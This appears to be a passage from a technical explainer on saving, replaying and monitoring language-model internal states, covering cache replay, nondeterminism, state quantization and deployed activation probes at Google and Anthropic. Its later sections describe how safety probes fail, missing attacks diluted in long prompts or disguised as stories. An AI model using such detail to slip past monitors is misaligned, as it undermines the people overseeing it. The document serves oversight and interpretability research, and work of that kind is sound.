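The convolution buffers are small and easy to overlook. If a snapshot taken between "Ana" and "10" left them out, the resumed model might store 10 under a key that contains no information about Ana.

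A snapshot leaves out the residual vectors, which most probes and lenses read, but an investigator can recompute them. In a transformer, running token 500 again with the first 499 cache entries gives its residual vectors at every layer. A recurrent layer also needs its state from just before token 500, which can't be recovered from a later state, so the investigator would have to save states at intervals. The recurrent state of Qwen3-Next takes about 75 MB at four bytes per number. Saving it every 1,000 tokens would take 7.5 GB for a text of 100,000 tokens, while the tokens would fit in 400 KB.

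### Replaying the text

Keeping only the tokens and the model's weights takes much less storage than saving the internal states. If the computation is deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same numbers, an investigator can run the text again and record any internal state. The investigator doesn't need the random seed, because they can feed in the recorded reply instead of sampling a new one. The record has to include everything the model read, such as hidden instructions, search results and reasoning that the user never saw.

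A replay removes much of the disadvantage of a recurrent state. Nobody can tell from a final memory of (22, 16) whether the text gave one code or two, but during a replay the investigator can log each key and value as the layer writes it, which recovers the separate entries that were summed. How a model stores information therefore limits what someone can decode from a snapshot, but not which internal numbers they can obtain with a replay.

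### Why the same text can give different numbers

Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the sum. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

Servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the software divides up the sums differently for different batch sizes. One person's results can therefore depend on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identifies this as the main reason models give varying replies even when the software always picks the most likely token. The unpredictable order in which parallel processors finish rarely affects these calculations, although it is more often given as the explanation.

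Thinking Machines Lab gave a model with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and got 80 different replies. All the replies matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the software always added numbers in the same order, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, using a fixed order took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode, for the widely used serving program SGLang, that also works with random sampling and reused caches.

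*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds that the number and version of the processors affect replies, as batch size does, especially in models that write out long reasoning. An investigator who wants an exact replay needs a record of the hardware and software as well as the text.

An approximate replay is often good enough. If the investigator feeds in the recorded tokens, the text stays identical to the original, and only small differences in the internal numbers remain. These differences matter most when two options were nearly tied. Someone who replayed one of the eight unusual Feynman replies would probably find that "Queens" scored slightly higher, and might never reproduce the choice they were trying to explain.

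### Missing and misplaced cache entries

Some servers delete cache entries to save memory. A replay from the full text would restore those entries, so the investigator would be examining a model with access to more stored context than the original had.

*When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold* (2026) shows how deleting cache entries could mislead a monitor. It tested a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on harmful requests with about 2,000 tokens of filler. After the deletions, the model used fewer of the standard phrases that a keyword search counts as refusals, but a trained classifier still labeled nearly all the replies as refusals. A second classifier gave a refusal rate of 95.0% with the full cache and 95.5% when the model kept 30% of it. To reproduce the original wording, a recorder would have to log which entries the software deleted and when.

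Deleted text can also leave traces in the entries that remain. In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) had a model read worked examples followed by a question, then deleted the cache entries for the examples. The model answered 62.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 58.4% when it never saw the examples and 63.4% when it kept their entries. The question's entries therefore held most of the benefit of the examples, which an investigator would lose by replaying only the question's text.

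A fault in the serving software can let a model read cache entries from someone else's conversation, and the text record would not show it. *KVGuard* (2026) describes a checker that records which request owns each block of cache memory and whether its contents are valid, then tests every read against that record. With a log of failed checks, an investigator would know when not to trust a replay.

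### Rounding errors that build up in a recurrent state

Servers can also save memory by quantizing a store, which means storing each number in fewer bits. This is riskier for a recurrent state than for a cache, because the software rounds a cached key or value only once but has to round a recurrent matrix again after every update.

Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *STEPQuant*, derive how the errors carry over. For Gated DeltaNet, if E is the total error in the stored matrix and ε is the error from the latest rounding, then

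E_t = α_t E_{t−1} (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + ε_t.

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector it multiplies unchanged. Decay shrinks the old error, and the delta rule removes some of it along the current key. If each rounding adds an independent error of size 1 and only decay reduces it, the total error settles around 1/√(1 − α²), which is about 7 for α = 0.99 and 22 for α = 0.999. Heads that retain information for longer should therefore accumulate more error, and Yao and colleagues found this pattern across the 2,304 recurrent heads of Qwen3.8-27B (a rank correlation of 0.80).

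With 32-bit states, Qwen3.8-27B averaged 80.6% on seven tests of reasoning and programming. Simply rounding the states reduced the average to 71.9% at 8 bits, 45.0% at 6 bits and 12.7% at 4 bits. Yao and colleagues restored the average to 80.6% with about 6 bits by giving more precision to heads with large, long-lasting errors and by scaling the rows and columns of each matrix separately.

If a server used simple 6-bit rounding, a replay at full precision would give a much more accurate state than the one that produced the original answers. To reproduce the original state, the investigator would have to round with the same settings and at the same points. The server rounds the state after each token it generates, so processing the whole reply at once, like a prompt, would skip most of the rounding errors.

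### Serving software that changes where the memory is

A recording tool that copies only a head's stored matrix may also miss recent writes. The usual software rewrites the whole matrix of a Gated DeltaNet head at every token, even though each write consists of only a key and a correction. *DeltaLog* (Lin, Sun and Sun, 2026) avoids most of this work by adding each write to a short log instead. In the paper's settings for Gated DeltaNet, the software merges the log into the matrix at every eighth token, so the stored matrix can be up to seven tokens out of date.

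To get the current state, a recorder has to combine the two:

W_t = d W_base + Σᵢ (d/dᵢ) uᵢ kᵢᵀ

W_base is the stored matrix, and uᵢ and kᵢ are the logged corrections and keys. The total decay since the last merge is d, and dᵢ is the value of d when the software logged write i. Suppose there is no decay and the last merge came just after Ana's code, so the stored matrix is (10, 0). Ben's code is in the log as a correction of 14 under the key (0.6, 0.8). A tool that read only the stored matrix would miss Ben's code. Adding the logged write to the matrix gives the correct state, (18.4, 11.2). The log also keeps the most recent writes separate until the next merge, which can help an investigator.

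*HiSparse* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) moves most of an attention cache off the accelerator, the processor that runs the model. It is designed for sparse attention, in which each layer uses a quick scoring step to select some cache entries and attends only to those. The system keeps the full cache in the server's ordinary memory and copies entries to the accelerator when a layer selects them. In the model GLM-5.1, a layer selects 2,048 entries at a time. If the accelerator has room for twice that many, it holds about 3% of each layer's entries for a 128,000-token text.

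A tool that searched only the accelerator could easily miss Ana's code. To record the full state, a tool would need to copy the full cache from ordinary memory and the compact keys for the scoring step from the accelerator. Logging the selected positions would also help, since an entry that a layer didn't select can't have affected that layer's attention at that step. Xie and colleagues have added the system to SGLang, so investigators may already encounter it.

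Neither system changes what the model is meant to compute, so an ordinary replay gives the same states apart from rounding. This isn't true of *SPARE*, by Wan, Zheng and Chen (2026), which makes the recurrent state itself smaller. For each head, it chooses a few directions in advance and keeps only the part of each key along them. It stores the result as a narrow matrix C. A recorder that has P, the head's fixed matrix of directions, can calculate a full-size matrix C Pᵀ from C.

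The calculation can't restore what the compression removed. If a head keeps only the direction (1, 0), Ben's key, (0.6, 0.8), shrinks to 0.6, and the method strengthens the write to compensate. Once both codes are stored, the memory is the single number 33.3. Ben's query returns 0.6 × 33.3 = 20, but Ana's returns 33.3 instead of 10, and no other query can separate the two codes. Without compression, the query (1, −0.75) would still have returned Ana's 10.

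Wan and colleagues tested the method on a Gated DeltaNet with 1.3 billion parameters. Cutting the state from 48 to 6 MiB reduced accuracy on a four-choice retrieval test from 70.5% to 56.8%. An investigator who replayed the text without compression might find a fact that the running model had lost.

### Caches that don't come from text

Some caches have no text to replay because their keys and values were trained directly. In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) prepare such a cache for a long document by having the model write questions and answers about parts of it. They then adjust the keys and values by gradient descent until a model with the small cache makes nearly the same predictions as one with the document's text in its context. The model's weights stay fixed. On tests with long documents, these caches matched ordinary reading while using 38.6 times less memory.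 *Cartridges at Scale* (2026) extends the method to large document collections.

To replay a conversation that used a trained cache, the investigator needs a saved copy of that cache, because running the document through the model would produce an ordinary one. Companies could easily keep copies, since they reuse each trained cache many times. Interpreting the cache is harder, because its trained entries don't correspond to tokens and have no residual vectors for a lens or probe to read. *Learned Structure in Cartridges* (2025), an early study of these caches, describes the keys as routers that different caches can share. If that is right, most of the information specific to a document should be in the values.

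Models can also pass caches to each other. In Fu and colleagues' main method, two models read the same question, and a small trained network converts the first model's cache and adds it to the second's. The second model's answers were about 3 to 5% more accurate than when the first model wrote its analysis as text. An investigator could recompute the second model's cache from the text, but would also need the weights of both models and the connecting network.

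The same applies to any hidden change during reading, such as the vectors Lindsey added when testing Claude. *Latent Introspection* (2026) describes a similar test on a model with 32 billion parameters. A replay would reproduce such a vector's effect on the cache only if the record listed the vector.

### Probes on deployed models

Companies can avoid replaying a model's state by using probes while the model runs. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* notes that a model's activations are normally "used, then discarded", but a probe can check them first with almost no extra computation.

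Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both described such probes in detail. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. They read the residual stream of Gemini 2.5 Flash at one middle layer and every position in the prompt. The probes in the research study *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) also read a fairly central layer, the 31st of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B.

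A probe scores each token, but combining the scores over a long text is difficult. Suppose a prompt has 900,000 tokens, and the 50 that make up an attack score +10 while the rest score −1. The average is −0.999, so the attack barely changes it. Taking the highest single score would catch the attack, but a long harmless text has many chances to produce one high score by accident. The table shows Kramár and colleagues' results with different methods. The last method is a language model instructed to classify the text, and all the others were trained on short prompts.

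| Method | Attacks missed in long prompts | False alarms on ordinary long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, learned weighted average | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe, highest average in any 10-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% |

They chose the probe with 10-token windows, which costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model classifier. The probe did much worse on attacks that another model had disguised as stories, missing 42% of them. Running Gemini 2.5 Flash only when the probe was uncertain gave a lower overall error than running it every time, at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error overlap. The findings informed the probes that Google now uses on Gemini.

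*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's linear probe for detecting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe reads activations from all layers of Claude at once, because using fewer layers let more attacks through. It scores each token as Claude writes and keeps a moving average of the scores, so it stores only one number between tokens.

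For a model the size of Gemma 3 27B, a probe like this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. During a one-month trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of traffic for refusal. Anthropic puts the total extra computation at about 1%.

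### Systems that read the stored memory

Both companies' probes read activations and have no direct access to the attention cache or a recurrent state. They can therefore detect stored information only when it affects the token the model is processing.

A few research systems read the cache. In *Beyond Speedup*, Xing, Li and colleagues (2026) average each token's cached values across layers and measure how much the result changes from one token to the next. They use these changes to estimate whether the model's answer is correct. On a set of mathematics problems, the best version ranked a right answer from Qwen2-7B above a wrong one 84% of the time, compared with 77% for a similar, older method that uses the residual stream. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figure was only 64%, below the 73% that the older method achieved on a slightly earlier Llama model.

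Xing and colleagues argue that using the cache takes less extra memory because the server already stores it, whereas saving residual vectors takes a lot. That is a good reason to use the cache for analysis after the model has run, but it matters less for live monitoring, since Anthropic's probe doesn't need to save the vectors it reads.

*Prefix Probing* (2025) reads the cache indirectly. It adds short test strings to a text the model has already processed and uses the model's predictions to detect harmful content. The model reuses the cache for that text, so the extra computation depends mainly on the number and length of the strings.

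The closest example of a monitor for recurrent states is a small prototype. *The Reservoir Attention Network* (2026) attaches a recurrent network with fixed weights to a pretrained transformer. A linear probe on the added network's state predicted elapsed time almost perfectly (R² = 0.995), compared with R² = 0.16 for a probe on the current input. Detecting harmful intent, which the paper leaves to future work, is far harder than predicting elapsed time. Wang and Reid's lens can read concepts from the recurrent states of language models, but they tested it on research prompts, not as a monitor for a deployed model.
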